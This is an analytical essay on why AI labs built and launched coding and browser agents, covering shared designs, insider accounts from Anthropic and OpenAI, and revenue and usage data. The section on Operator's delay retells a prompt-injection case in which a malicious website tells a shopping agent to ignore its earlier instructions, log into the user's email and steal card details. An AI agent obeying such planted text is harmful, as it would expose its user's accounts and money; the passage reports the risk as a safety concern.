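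CLAUDE.md, codex.md and GEMINI.md are similar enough that they may be copies of one idea. But all three also resemble README.md, the file programmers have long used to explain their projects to one another, so three teams that needed somewhere to put instructions for an agent could easily have thought of the idea separately.

AGENTS.md is a clearer case, because several companies are unlikely to have chosen the same new name by chance. They openly adopted it so that a project whose programmers use five different agents wouldn't need five files with the same contents.

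### Skills

Skills are the best-documented case of one lab taking up another's design. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* introduced them on October 16, 2025. A skill is a folder containing a text file of instructions for a particular kind of job, such as filling in a PDF form, and sometimes programs or reference material. At the start of a session, the model receives only each skill's name and a short description. It loads the full instructions when a task calls for them, so a large library of skills takes up little of the model's limited input space.

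*OpenAI are quietly adopting skills, now available in ChatGPT and Codex CLI* (Willison, 2025) reported on December 12, 57 days after Anthropic's release, that the feature had appeared in two of OpenAI's products. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly adopts Anthropic’s modular skills framework to boost agent capabilities*, a user, Elias Judin, had found files named "skill.md" in folders for PDFs and spreadsheets. Two companies could easily both decide to store instructions for recurring jobs, but it is much less likely that both would independently put them in a folder with a file of that name.

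Anthropic published skills as an open standard six days later, on December 18. One of its product managers told VentureBeat that Microsoft had already adopted them in GitHub and in its code editor, VS Code, as had Cursor and other coding agents. OpenAI was not on the first list of adopters, but by December 20 it had added skills to the Codex documentation and the standard's website displayed the Codex logo, as Willison (2025) noted. OpenAI's use of skills had looked like quiet copying on December 12, but about a week later it had become open adoption. The design was the same on both dates, so a feature's design alone cannot show whether a lab quietly copied it or openly adopted it.

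Google added skills later. In *Welcome to Google Cloud Next '26*, Kurian (2026) listed "Skills" among the new features of Google's business app that April. Dotson reports that the Gemini agent Google announced in October comes with a library of skills, and that employees can publish their own to a company registry or have an agent turn a finished task into a reusable skill. The timing of Google's skills and the way they work make Anthropic's influence likely. The shared name is weak evidence by itself, since Amazon had called the add-ons for its Alexa assistant "skills" since 2015.

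The history of skills shows that labs watch each other closely and can respond within two months. But OpenAI and Google were both selling agents well before skills existed, so this history cannot show that either lab built agents because a rival had.

### Agents that run on a rival's model

Nearly all of the 30 agents in the index run on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues found that only the frontier labs and Chinese developers ran their own models. Nine of the 13 business platforms let customers choose among models from several companies, while HubSpot's agents used only OpenAI's.

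If ten companies sell agents that run on Claude, each has made its own decision to sell an agent, but all ten products depend on Claude having become good enough. Their launches are therefore not ten separate signs that the technology was ready.

Microsoft's Copilot Cowork shares even more with its source. Microsoft states that it integrated "the technology behind Claude Cowork", and IDM's *Claude is now inside your M365 tenant* reports that the two products use the same harness, so any resemblance between them is by design. Microsoft's decision to sell the product still offers some evidence about why companies launched agents. Kahn (2026) describes the launch as an attempt to fight off growing competition in agents. Under the readiness explanation, a company launches when its own models are good enough, but Microsoft licensed another company's technology instead of waiting. That somewhat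 favors competitive pressure or imitation, though a company with many office customers might do the same simply because it expected a profit.

Google's Gemini agent can run a simple job on a small, fast Gemini model and a long one on Google's flagship, Argon, or it can use Claude. Google has long had the models and staff to build an agent by itself, so the agent is reasonable evidence of what Google could do alone when it runs on Gemini. It is not an independent case when it uses Claude, because a good result is then evidence about Anthropic's model.

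Google's explanation, according to 字母榜, is that the best model may change every few months and that different jobs suit different models. The publication suspects a simpler reason, which is that Google's own model is weaker than Claude. In Google's own comparison, Argon scored 57.4% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a terminal, while Claude Opus 5.5 scored 66.4%. On FrontierSWE v2, a coding test, the scores were 55.0% and 62.3%. The day before Google's announcement, Elon Musk had said that his company's Grok Bot would also choose the best model for each task, with Claude among the options. Meta instead ran Muse on its own model, which was not at the top of the rankings. Evidently, a company can sell a popular agent without having the best model, and perhaps without having its own model.

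### Where the designs differ

The clearest difference is where the agent works. Claude Code began in the user's terminal, where it could use the programs and files already on the computer. The cloud version of Codex worked in a remote sandbox. This limited the damage it could do, but the user had to recreate the project's setup there, as Willison did with his database. OpenAI kept the sandbox offline until June 2025, when it let users turn on internet access. Even the preset list of permitted sites had 71 entries, any of which might have given an attacker a way to extract data.

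These differences shrank as each lab added what the other had. OpenAI already had a terminal agent when it launched the cloud version of Codex, and Anthropic released a cloud version of Claude Code in October 2025. Willison called the cloud version of Claude Code Anthropic's "answer to" Codex and Jules, with "a very similar shape". That is one outside observer's judgment, and moving a successful agent to the cloud is a fairly obvious next step. But Anthropic had five months to study Codex before the release, so imitation is more plausible here than in most of the first launches.

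Products with the same harness can also differ. According to VentureBeat, Claude Cowork works on the user's computer in folders the user has opened to it, while Copilot Cowork works in Microsoft's cloud with a company's emails, meetings and files. The companies chose differently because they had different customers and existing products.

Staufer and colleagues found other differences among the 30 agents. Three of the five Chinese agents that operate a screen can use phones or whole computers, which is less common elsewhere. Eight of the 13 business platforms let customers build an agent by arranging boxes on a visual canvas. ChatGPT agent is the only agent in the index that attaches a digital signature to its requests so that websites can verify where they came from. Six agents instead identify themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser.

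There would be fewer of these differences if the task had determined every detail or the labs had copied one another entirely. Even if the labs had little choice about whether to sell an agent, they seem to have had a good deal of freedom in deciding what kind to sell.

### Whether the labs converged without copying

Several labs probably did arrive at the basic loop without copying a rival's product, as some people claim, because the idea was already public. In October 2022, researchers at Princeton and Google published ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools, and AutoGPT made a crude version famous the following spring. But labs that learned the loop from the same paper did not invent it independently.

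The claim is false for MCP, AGENTS.md and skills, which spread from one company to others. For the rest of the design, the evidence is thin. Seven of the 30 agents in the index have an open-source harness, which anyone can inspect or reuse. The other 23 are closed, and outsiders can rarely tell what their developers borrowed. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also let other developers build their own agents on the framework behind Claude Code, according to 字母榜.

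The labs may also have resembled one another before they built any agents. In *A narrowing of AI research?*, Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022) used software to sort AI papers posted online up to August 2020 into topics, based on their abstracts. They then measured how widely research was spread across those topics. On two of their three measures, diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stagnated from 2017.

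Private firms accounted for about 10% of participation in AI research, ten times their share in other fields. When the researchers drew equal samples of 1,000 papers, those involving firms covered a narrower range on every measure. The firms concentrated on deep learning, the approach behind today's language models, and on the computing hardware it needs. But when the researchers compared 188 organizations and adjusted for how much each one published, most of the differences between companies and other institutions were no longer statistically significant. Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest organizations, as were MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley, where many of the labs' researchers trained.

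The study measured the topics of papers, not the designs of products, and its data end four years before the agent launches. Its results could also simply mean that researchers moved to deep learning because it worked. But Klinger and colleagues describe how a field can also narrow because anyone who keeps developing an alternative technology bears the whole cost and gets only a small part of the benefit. Researchers then concentrate on the leading approach even when more variety would be better for everyone. If that happened in AI, the labs were all ready to build the same kind of agent in 2024 partly because so few people had worked on alternatives.

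## Accounts from inside the companies

Launch dates and product designs reveal little about why companies build agents. The people who built them sometimes know when a project began, who asked for it, and which rivals their managers were watching. Insiders have described four episodes in some detail: the origins of Claude Code, the origins of Codex, the delay of OpenAI's Operator, and OpenAI's change of strategy in March 2026. All four took place at Anthropic or OpenAI, so they cannot show why Google, Meta or the Chinese labs built agents.

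### Claude Code

Boris Cherny joined Anthropic in September 2024 and worked in a tiny team called Labs, which built features out of odd ideas without knowing whether they would work. Nobody told him to make a coding product. He explained in Platformer's *Claude Code's creator on the end of the software engineer* that he wanted to learn how to use Anthropic's API, which lets programmers send requests to a model from their own code. He built the easiest thing he could in a couple of days. It ran in a terminal, so he didn't have to design an app.

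In an early test, Cherny asked Claude what music he was listening to. Claude wrote a little code in AppleScript, a language Cherny doesn't know, to open his music player, and told him. Cherny would not have thought to answer the question that way. He posted the result on Anthropic's internal chat and got two reactions.

The tool spread anyway, first to the people who sat near Cherny and then to people further away. When he released a version to the whole company, 20% of Anthropic's engineers began using it on the first day. Dario Amodei asked him whether he was forcing engineers to use it, according to Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026).

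Cherny attributes this to a "product overhang", meaning that the model could already do something useful but nobody had built a product that let it. Most coding products of the time completed the line a programmer was typing. Cherny says both that line completion was the best Claude 3.5 Sonnet could do and that the model could do much more than any product allowed. These statements are hard to reconcile unless he means that line completion was the best anyone had got out of the model. The music test suggests that it could indeed do more than products allowed.

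His account supports the technical readiness explanation. He mentions other companies' coding tools only as examples of what he did not build, and a prototype that takes two days to make must get most of its ability from the model. But if there was an overhang, the model had been good enough for some time before anyone acted on it, so the date of Claude Code depended partly on when a curious employee happened to start experimenting. Luck matters less to whether such a tool would ever exist, because if one person could build a first version in a few days, somebody at some lab would probably have done it before long.

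Anthropic had also chosen a direction before Cherny had his idea. Early on, he says, the company didn't know whether it wanted to build products, but any product would have to involve coding, because that would help Anthropic train better coding models and study safety. So although nobody ordered Claude Code, it was close to what the company wanted, and Anthropic might not have developed an equally clever prototype for planning holidays.

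Neither of those reasons required Anthropic to sell Claude Code. It could have had some of the benefit by keeping the tool for its own staff. But its engineers had taken up the tool without being told to, so programmers elsewhere would probably pay for it. This is better evidence that agents were profitable than that Anthropic had no choice.

Cherny has an interest in the story because he runs Claude Code, and an accidental discovery that colleagues can't stop using is good publicity for him and for the model. Casey Newton, who interviewed him for Platformer, discloses that his own fiancé works at Anthropic. The anecdote about Amodei also comes from Cherny, so it does not corroborate the rest of his account.

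### Codex

OpenAI planned a coding agent before Claude Code was public. Calvin French-Owen, who helped launch Codex, gives the fullest account in *Reflections on OpenAI* (calv.info), which he wrote three weeks after leaving the company in mid-2025. In November 2024, OpenAI set a goal of launching a coding agent in 2025. By February 2025, it had a few internal tools that used its models very well, and French-Owen writes that "we were feeling the pressure to launch a coding-specific agent."

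Two groups merged, a little chaotically, into a team of about 17 that built the cloud version of Codex in seven weeks from the first line of code. In that time they wrote the software that runs the agent's sandboxes and fine-tuned a model to edit code. They worked until 11 or midnight most nights, and most weekends too. French-Owen, who had a newborn at home, says it was probably the hardest he had worked in nearly a decade.

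Codex launched on May 16, so OpenAI must have written the first line around March 28, about a month after Anthropic released Claude Code. That gives the project at least three plausible start dates: the goal in November, the prototypes that existed by February, and the product's own code in late March. Someone who knew only about the November goal would conclude that OpenAI had not copied Claude Code, while someone who knew only about the March date would suspect that it had.

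The November date suggests that OpenAI would have built a coding agent even without Claude Code, and it is the best evidence on that question. It explains little about why the team was in such a hurry. French-Owen doesn't name a company as the source of the pressure, but he says that OpenAI paid close attention to Meta, Google and Anthropic, and that he was sure they were watching OpenAI too. The Information reported that OpenAI was putting more effort into its programming tools because of competition from Anthropic.

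French-Owen also supports the readiness explanation. Directly after describing the pressure, he writes that the models had clearly become really useful for coding, citing the "explosion" of tools for vibe coding, in which a person describes a program and lets AI write it. So OpenAI's staff judged what models could do partly by looking at what other companies were selling.

Even someone who was there would therefore find it hard to tell how much OpenAI was responding to the technology being ready and how much to its rivals. Better models led other companies to release more coding tools, which would have persuaded people at OpenAI both that the technology worked and that the company was in danger of missing out. An information cascade also begins with companies learning from one another's products, but OpenAI was not relying on the crowd, because it had good evidence from its own prototypes.

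Small groups at OpenAI had built three or four of these prototypes without asking permission before the company decided to launch. French-Owen says that unrelated teams there quite often converged on the same idea, and that he must have seen half a dozen overlapping code libraries for things like agent loops. These teams converged without commercial rivalry, since none stood to lose customers to another, but they did have the same models, read the same news and perhaps compete for credit.

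Two other members of the team, Hanson Wang and Alexander Embiricos, described the design in Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI Codex Team*, an episode of the investment firm's podcast. The team had tried many forms before choosing an agent that works alone and comes back with a pull request. They knew of Claude Code and Cursor, which worked alongside the programmer, and deliberately built something different. French-Owen calls this "a bit of a gamble", because the models could work for minutes at a time but not yet for hours. Many testers of an early version did not find it very useful, and the team had to teach users to start many tasks at once instead of perfecting one. A company that only wanted to copy Claude Code would have built something closer to it.

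Wang also said that the model had not been ready when they started. OpenAI's reasoning models could beat almost everyone at the company in programming contests, but they often wrote code that a professional team would not accept. The researchers had to train a model to match the style of existing code, test its work properly and describe its changes clearly. Embiricos compared this training to giving a brilliant graduate the first three years of a job.

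This complicates the readiness explanation, which treats the arrival of good models as outside a lab's control. OpenAI wanted a coding agent, trained a model to be one, and then launched because the model was ready. Readiness explains when OpenAI launched, but not why it decided to train the model.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has admitted that the company was slow to make that decision. He told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman* that OpenAI had led in programming contests but had fallen behind on real companies' messy code, and that it became "very serious" about the problem around the middle of 2025, after it had already launched Codex. The goal of November 2024 evidently did not make coding agents a top priority, and OpenAI's commitment grew as its rivals' products succeeded.

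Wang and Embiricos were promoting a new product, and Wang already knew one of the hosts from a Sequoia program for startups. French-Owen no longer worked for OpenAI, though he was proud of Codex and thought he might go back. His account is more useful than theirs because he mentions the pressure, which a company advertising its product would have little reason to bring up.

### Operator's delay

OpenAI wanted to build an agent that uses a computer before it had any rivals in the field, but Anthropic released one first. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, Brockman recalled that in November 2015, when the company had barely begun, its founders imagined an AI that would see the pixels on a screen and use a keyboard and mouse.

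In January 2025, about two weeks before Operator came out, The Information reported that worries about prompt injection were delaying its release. Landymore retells the report's example in *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*. A user asks an agent to buy something, and the agent ends up on a malicious website containing instructions to ignore its earlier instructions, log in to the user's email and steal their credit card details. An OpenAI employee explained that an agent is more exposed to such attacks than a chatbot because it browses the web, and that it can do more damage once an attacker controls it.

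Some OpenAI employees were taken aback by what they saw as Anthropic's "laissez faire" attitude. When Anthropic released computer use, it acknowledged the risk and advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data. Wojciech Zaremba, one of OpenAI's founders, publicly criticized the release and, according to The Decoder, said OpenAI would have received "tons of hate" for doing the same.

Anthropic had already argued, in a statement quoted by Sherwood News, that it was better to start dealing with safety problems now than to add computer use for the first time to a model "with much more serious risks". This justified its early launch, just as people at OpenAI justified their company's late one by saying it was being careful. Leaked safety worries are a flattering explanation for a late product, and OpenAI may also have needed the time to make Operator work.

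The length of the delay is unclear. Executives told staff in November to expect Operator in January, and it launched that month. OpenAI may have already pushed back an earlier date by November, or people may have called it a delay only because Anthropic had launched three months before.

Even if OpenAI did wait several months for safety reasons, the delay is weak evidence against the claim that competition forced labs to offer agents. A lab may have to offer agents to compete and still be able to launch a few months after a rival. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a careful lab would wait three months 40% of the time if agents were necessary and 50% of the time if they were merely profitable. The delay would then favor the view that agents were merely profitable by only 1.25 to 1. It does count against the idea that labs launch as soon as a rival does, whatever the risks.

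OpenAI's decision to launch is more informative than its decision to wait, because it launched without having solved prompt injection. In December 2025, eleven months later, the company wrote that the problem was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI must have decided that some remaining risk was acceptable, at least in a research preview for subscribers paying $200 a month.

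OpenAI's engineers may have reduced the risk enough to satisfy themselves, or managers may have felt less able to wait as more companies announced agents. Zaremba's complaint suggests another possibility. If OpenAI was afraid of public anger, Anthropic's release made launching safer for OpenAI, because critics could no longer single it out. This would be a mild case of reputational herding.

OpenAI would probably have lost little by waiting longer. ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator, lost most of its paying users within a few months of launch, according to a person with knowledge of the project who spoke to The Information. But OpenAI's managers couldn't have known this in January 2025, and may have sincerely but wrongly believed they had no choice.

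### OpenAI's change of strategy in March 2026

Eighteen months after Cherny joined Anthropic, his side project, Claude Code, had become one of the main reasons for a reorganization at OpenAI. Fidji Simo, OpenAI's head of applications, told a company-wide meeting in March 2026 that Anthropic's gains should be a "wake-up call". Anthropic had won over programmers and businesses, largely with Claude Code and Cowork, while OpenAI was also working on video, a web browser, shopping and hardware. "We cannot miss this moment because we are distracted by side quests," she said, according to Quartz's account of a Wall Street Journal report. She added that OpenAI was acting as if it were in a "code red".

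Tech Brew's *OpenAI's new main quest is an old one* recounts that Simo also reportedly said OpenAI's habit of trying to "do everything all at once" had let Anthropic catch up. Nothing in the other three cases is as direct as a senior executive naming a rival and the market where it was winning, and telling staff that their work would change as a result.

On March 24, OpenAI said it would shut down Sora, its app for making and sharing AI videos, along with its website and developer version. A deal with Disney collapsed at the same time. Disney was to license more than 200 characters to OpenAI and invest $1 billion in the company, but no money had changed hands, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). OpenAI had recently planned to move video into ChatGPT, but PetaPixel's *OpenAI Kills Sora and Loses Disney's $1B Investment* (2026) reports that chief executive Sam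 Altman told staff ChatGPT would not support video either.

eWeek's *OpenAI's Reset* (2026) describes how OpenAI moved people and computing power to Codex. The company also merged the teams behind Codex and ChatGPT and planned a single "superapp" built around agents. According to Villpress reporter Esther Speak, Simo complained in a memo that the company's separate apps had slowed it down and made it harder to reach the quality it wanted.

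OpenAI might have dropped some of these products even without pressure from Anthropic, and a company may find it easier to blame a rival than its own unpopular products. Sora reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, but its downloads had dropped 45% by January. It also used a lot of computing power when every frontier lab was short of it. Users had mostly ignored Instant Checkout, a ChatGPT shopping feature that OpenAI scaled back, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Cleaned House and Threw Out Sora, Disney, and More*. The Information noted that the retreat from shopping had begun about two weeks before the press reported Simo's speech.

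The cut to the Atlas browser was different because OpenAI moved the browser's built-in agent into the new ChatGPT app. OpenAI was reorganizing its agents rather than choosing them over something else, although The Next Web's *OpenAI is killing its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026) says that the company was cutting side projects to chase Anthropic.

The new discipline also had limits. Altman indicated that OpenAI was keeping its hardware plans. In early April, a few weeks after telling staff to avoid side quests, Simo announced that OpenAI was buying a talk show, Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026) reported.

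The executives may also have been thinking about investors. The Journal described the new focus as preparation for a possible public offering later that year. In June, *OpenAI readies 'superapp' pivot ahead of planned IPO, FT reports* (Goria, 2026) gave the same two motives for the overhaul of ChatGPT: the coming offering and competition with Anthropic. These motives are hard to separate, because a rival that is winning business customers also shows investors what a successful AI company looks like.

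OpenAI had been selling agents for 14 months when Simo gave her speech, which was about how much of the company should work on them rather than whether to have them. Her remarks are strong evidence that a rival's success can change a lab's priorities, but much weaker evidence that a lab without agents would have had to build some.

### How far to trust the accounts

OpenAI's leaders gave different audiences different reasons for the same change of strategy. An OpenAI spokesperson explained the end of Sora to Engadget without mentioning any competitor (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*), and the other public explanations were similar.

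| Speaker | Audience | Reason given | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simo | Staff | Anthropic's gains, and too many distractions | Quartz |
| Simo | The public, on X | Companies go through phases of exploring and phases of refocusing | Speak |
| A spokesperson | Reporters | The company's focus, and growing demand for computing power | Engadget |
| Brockman | Podcast listeners | The technology had entered a new phase, and there was not enough computing power for everything | Kantrowitz |
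| Altman | *TIME* magazine | Missteps in product direction and in research | eWeek |

Only Simo's remarks to staff name Anthropic as the reason. Those remarks are not necessarily more candid than what executives say in public. A manager who wants people to give up projects they care about has good reason to point to an outside threat, whether or not that threat persuaded her. An executive on a podcast has as good a reason to talk about technology, because customers and investors would rather hear that a company is seizing an opportunity than that it is frightened.

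The reasons could also all be true. Scarce computing power forces a company to choose among its projects, and a rival's success helps it decide which.

Something similar happened in December 2025. Altman had declared a "code red" after Google released a strong new model, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 within weeks. Simo told reporters that the model was not a direct result of the code red (Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI aims to silence concerns it is falling behind*). Her account is plausible, but it leaves open whether the code red changed the release date.

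A statement is good evidence only if the speaker would have been unlikely to make it if it were false. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Brockman would credit the technology if it was the real reason for the change, and an 80% chance if the real reason was Anthropic. His explanation would then favor the technology by only about 1.1 to 1. Now suppose, again with invented numbers, that there was a 40% chance he would say OpenAI had been behind on coding if it was true, and a 5% chance if it was not. His admission would then favor the conclusion that it was true by 8 to 1.

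Admissions deserve extra weight for this reason, but less of it when they come with good news. Brockman immediately added that OpenAI had caught up. Altman spoke of missteps while presenting Astra, the model meant to correct them. When Stratechery suggested that OpenAI had been late to make businesses its main focus, Brockman himself brought up agents. He saw "some truth" in the view that OpenAI had been late to them, then argued that having a billion users would be an advantage.

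Hindsight distorts these accounts in another way. Cherny told his story after Claude Code had become a huge success, and he has donated a video of the music demonstration to a computer museum. Labs built other odd things at the same time, and OpenAI had several early versions of Codex, but interviewers rarely ask about the prototypes that colleagues tried once and forgot. Origin stories therefore make it seem more obvious than it was that agents would work.

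Brockman's memory of November 2015 has a similar problem. In an interview for the launch of a model whose main new strength was using computers, he described a vision from almost eleven years earlier. OpenAI's early research on web tasks partly supports his account. But the founders of a new AI company must have had many visions, and the launch gave him a reason to remember this one.

French-Owen wrote within two months of Codex's launch, so he had little time to forget events or to learn how things would turn out. But he says himself that he saw only part of the company. OpenAI had grown from about 1,000 people to more than 3,000 in a year, and it was so secretive that he could not tell anyone in detail what he was working on. An engineer can feel pressure to launch without knowing whether it began with a customer, a rival or a board member.

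Leaks aren't necessarily more candid than interviews, because somebody chooses what to leak. The public learned of Operator's delay because people at OpenAI described it to a reporter, and the story made them look more responsible than Anthropic. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Pivoting to a Focus on Business and Productivity Only* points out that the remarks Simo made in March also leaked. She can hardly have been surprised, since French-Owen regularly read news about OpenAI in the press before the company had announced it to its own staff. An executive who addresses thousands of employees under those conditions can expect the remarks to reach investors and Anthropic too.

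The leaked account of Simo's speech can seem better supported than it is because several outlets repeated the Journal's report. *OpenAI to cut back on side projects to focus on core business* (Arámburo, 2026), a Reuters story, cites the Journal as its source and notes that OpenAI declined to comment. Quartz, Gizmodo and Tech Brew also relied on the Journal. The Information reported the speech as well, so there are at most two independent reports of what Simo said.

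None of these insiders describes a meeting at which managers seriously considered staying out of agents. The closest is Cherny's remark that Anthropic once did not know whether it wanted to build products at all. Managers may never have raised staying out because rivals had made it unthinkable, as the necessity claim implies, or simply because they expected agents to make money. The most useful account would come from someone who argued against launching an agent, lost, and wrote down the other side's reasons at the time.

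## What customers used and paid for

If the labs had to offer agents, customers should have been leaving companies without them for companies with them. If the labs were herding, they would have launched agents regardless of demand, so some of the products should have had few users. Sales figures can help separate the two explanations, but they are hard to interpret because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offered agents by mid-2025, so a customer who moved among them was choosing one agent over another. Such moves show that the quality of an agent matters, but they are much weaker evidence about what would have happened to a lab that had none.

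### The growth of Claude Code and Codex

The best evidence that agents were inevitable is the growth of two coding agents. Anthropic announced that Claude Code reached $1 billion in run-rate revenue in November 2025, six months after its public release. By February it had passed $2.5 billion, according to Anthropic (2026). *Codex开始“反杀”Claude Code了吗？* (2026), an article in the Chinese business publication 虎嗅, puts it above $14 billion in June.

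Run-rate revenue, also called annualized revenue, is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. Evans (2026) gives Anthropic's formula as revenue from the previous 28 days multiplied by 13. For Codex, OpenAI has mostly published weekly user counts rather than revenue.

| Period | Claude Code, run-rate revenue | All of Anthropic, run-rate revenue | Codex, weekly users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | $1 billion (November) | $7 billion (October) | – |
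| Start of 2026 | – | $9 billion | About 600,000 |
| February and early March | Over $2.5 billion | $19 billion | 1.6 million |
| April | Over $10 billion | $30 billion | – |
| May and June | Over $14 billion (June) | Over $47 billion (May) | Over 5 million (June) |
| July and August | – | About $65 billion (July) | About 20 million (August) |
| September and October | – | About $80 billion (October) | Over 35 million, including ChatGPT Work (September) |

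Anthropic's totals come from Willison's *Anthropic acquires Bun* (2025), Evans, Anthropic itself and *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, which estimated the October figure. The early Codex numbers come from 虎嗅's *被骂了一年的Codex，怎么突然爆了？* (2026) and Kahn's *OpenAI sees Codex users spike to 1.6 million* (2026), which also reported Anthropic's $19 billion. The June number comes from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), and the September number from IT之家's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). The August figure is ambiguous because an OpenAI executive gave it for Codex alone, but internal data obtained by CNBC showed about the same number for all of OpenAI's coding and office agents together.

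Anthropic's announced revenue totals are close to those in the financial statements it filed to go public. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was $11.6 billion, or about $46 billion a year, compared with the $47 billion it had announced in May. The figures for Claude Code are less certain because they come from announcements and press reports. Comparing Anthropic's revenue with OpenAI's is also risky because, as Evans points out, Anthropic counts its revenue before paying the cloud companies that run its models for customers, while OpenAI counts what is left afterwards.

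Claude Code made up roughly 30% of Anthropic's run-rate revenue in the middle of 2026. That share understates the demand for agents, since many other companies run agents on Claude and pay Anthropic for each use. But some of the revenue did not reflect ordinary demand. *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* (Fried, 2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of the revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules. Some outside experts think many of these customers were using Claude's answers to train their own models.

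Spending per person also points to coding. Among business users on Anthropic's Enterprise plan, those without Claude Code spent an average of less than $75 a month in the third quarter of 2026, while the top 5% of those with it spent about 20 times as much, according to 极客公园's *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* (2026). That would be up to $1,500 a month. But this compares an average with the highest spenders, so it exaggerates the gap between a typical programmer and a typical colleague.

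### Did customers switch suppliers because of agents?

The clearest sign of switching comes from Ramp, whose software manages other firms' expenses. Kahn reports that Anthropic's share of business AI chatbot invoices in Ramp's data rose from just over 10% in February 2025 to more than 60% a year later. OpenAI's share fell from almost 90% to about 35%.

This is a large change, but OpenAI's share could have fallen without customers leaving. If Ramp's customers had spent $100 on chatbots in the first February, $90 of it with OpenAI, and $500 in the second, OpenAI's 35% share would have been $175, nearly twice what it received before. Ramp's customers are also not a random sample of businesses.

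The more serious problem for the necessity claim is that Anthropic overtook OpenAI even though OpenAI had agents throughout. OpenAI launched Operator in January 2025 and both versions of Codex that spring. Customers seem to have wanted either a better coding agent or a better model for coding, but the invoices are not enough to tell which.

Customers later moved toward OpenAI. The tracking firm TickerTrends estimated that Codex grew 20.8% in the four weeks to August 10, 2026 and Claude Code 5.2%, according to 虎嗅. Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes this to model quality, saying that people disliked several of Anthropic's new models but were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Sacra likewise describes companies that use both suppliers and shift work between them with each release.

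Customers who switch this easily would presumably be even more likely to leave a lab with no coding agent than a lab with a mediocre one. OpenAI's managers seem to have thought so when they reorganized the company around Codex in March 2026. This is the strongest argument in the sales data that labs needed a coding agent, although it is an inference about a hypothetical lab.

A lab could instead sell its model to companies that make coding agents, such as Cursor, and leave the harness to them. But those companies can switch to another model, whereas a lab with its own agent keeps a direct relationship with the customer. Cursor built its own Composer 2.5 on an open-weight model from the Chinese lab Moonshot, so it no longer had to rely entirely on Claude.

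But selling an agent can also drive customers away. Forbes reported that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic entered the same market with Claude for Legal. A lab that earns most of its money from other companies' products can lose revenue by competing with those companies, a risk that is easy to overlook when attention is on the race between labs.

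### Few users for browser agents

Agents for consumers did much worse. ChatGPT agent lost most of its users because nobody knew what it was for, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly ditches its "side quests" strategy*. 董 reported in *单周暴涨2.5倍、5个月涨了7倍！OpenAI的Codex用户已突破800万* that OpenAI began to phase out its Atlas browser in July 2026, less than a year after releasing it.

The loss of users is better evidence of weak demand than the end of Atlas or Operator. OpenAI folded both into other products, which a company might also do with something popular. Operator also never had much chance to attract users, because only subscribers paying $200 a month could use it at launch.

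ChatGPT kept growing, from more than 900 million weekly users in July 2026, according to 鲍's *OpenAI智能体用户突破1000万，ChatGPT Work发布后需求翻倍*, to more than 1.2 billion by the end of September. OpenAI's agents for coding and office work had about 10 million users in July, roughly 1% of ChatGPT's total, and about 3% of the total in September. So hundreds of millions of people kept using ChatGPT, though most of them ignored its browser agent. If consumers had been choosing their chatbot by its agent, an unpopular agent should have hurt OpenAI.

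Consumers may have stayed partly because no rival had a good browser agent either. A really useful one might still draw them away, and a lab could reasonably have worried about that in 2024. But that had not happened by the time OpenAI shut down Atlas.

At least six companies launched agents for browsers or computers between October 2024 and March 2025, and uptake at the best-known company was then weak. Herding would produce this pattern, but so would companies seeing the same impressive demonstrations and each honestly overestimating the market. The weak uptake is therefore stronger evidence against necessity than for herding.

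### Why coding agents sold better

A rough way to value an agent is to multiply the time a task takes by the chance that the agent completes it, then subtract the time spent explaining the task and checking the result. The numbers below are invented.

- **A programming job** takes a person three hours. The agent succeeds 70% of the time, and explaining and checking take 30 minutes. The average saving is 0.7 × 180 − 30, or 96 minutes.
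- **An online grocery order** takes ten minutes. The agent succeeds 80% of the time, and explaining and checking take five minutes. The average saving is 0.8 × 10 − 5, or three minutes.

The programming agent is worth far more despite failing more often. If both agents succeeded only half the time, the programmer would still save an hour on average and the shopper would save nothing. Even a perfect shopping agent could save only five minutes.

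An employer that pays a programmer $100 an hour recovers the price of a $200 subscription once the agent saves two hours of work. The shopper would have to place 40 orders to save two hours, and wouldn't be paid for that time.

Mistakes are also easier to catch and undo in code. A programmer can test an agent's work and discard a bad change, whereas a customer may discover a bad purchase only when it arrives. An agent browsing the web can also encounter malicious instructions, a risk that worried OpenAI before it launched Operator. A programmer's materials are already text files that a model can read, while shops design their websites for people using a screen and mouse.

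None of these advantages is limited to programmers. OpenAI's head of Codex, Thibault Sottiaux, told Kahn that there was "very little that is specific to coding" in the agent, because code can operate other software, such as a spreadsheet. Whether a task involves coding matters less than whether it is a long task whose results are easy to check or a short errand that is annoying to supervise. Many office jobs are somewhere in between.

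### Experimenting, paying and relying

Surveys tend to make agents look more widespread than sales do. The consulting firm McKinsey surveyed 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, and 62% of respondents said their organizations were at least experimenting with agents. Staufer and colleagues, who cite the result, warn that such estimates are prone to hype and conflicts of interest.

"At least experimenting" covers both a bank with one team testing a free trial and a software firm whose engineers use agents all day. Managers may also start pilot projects because they hear that every competitor is trying agents, just as a lab might launch a product because its rivals have. A high rate of experimenting is therefore compatible with almost any explanation of the launches.

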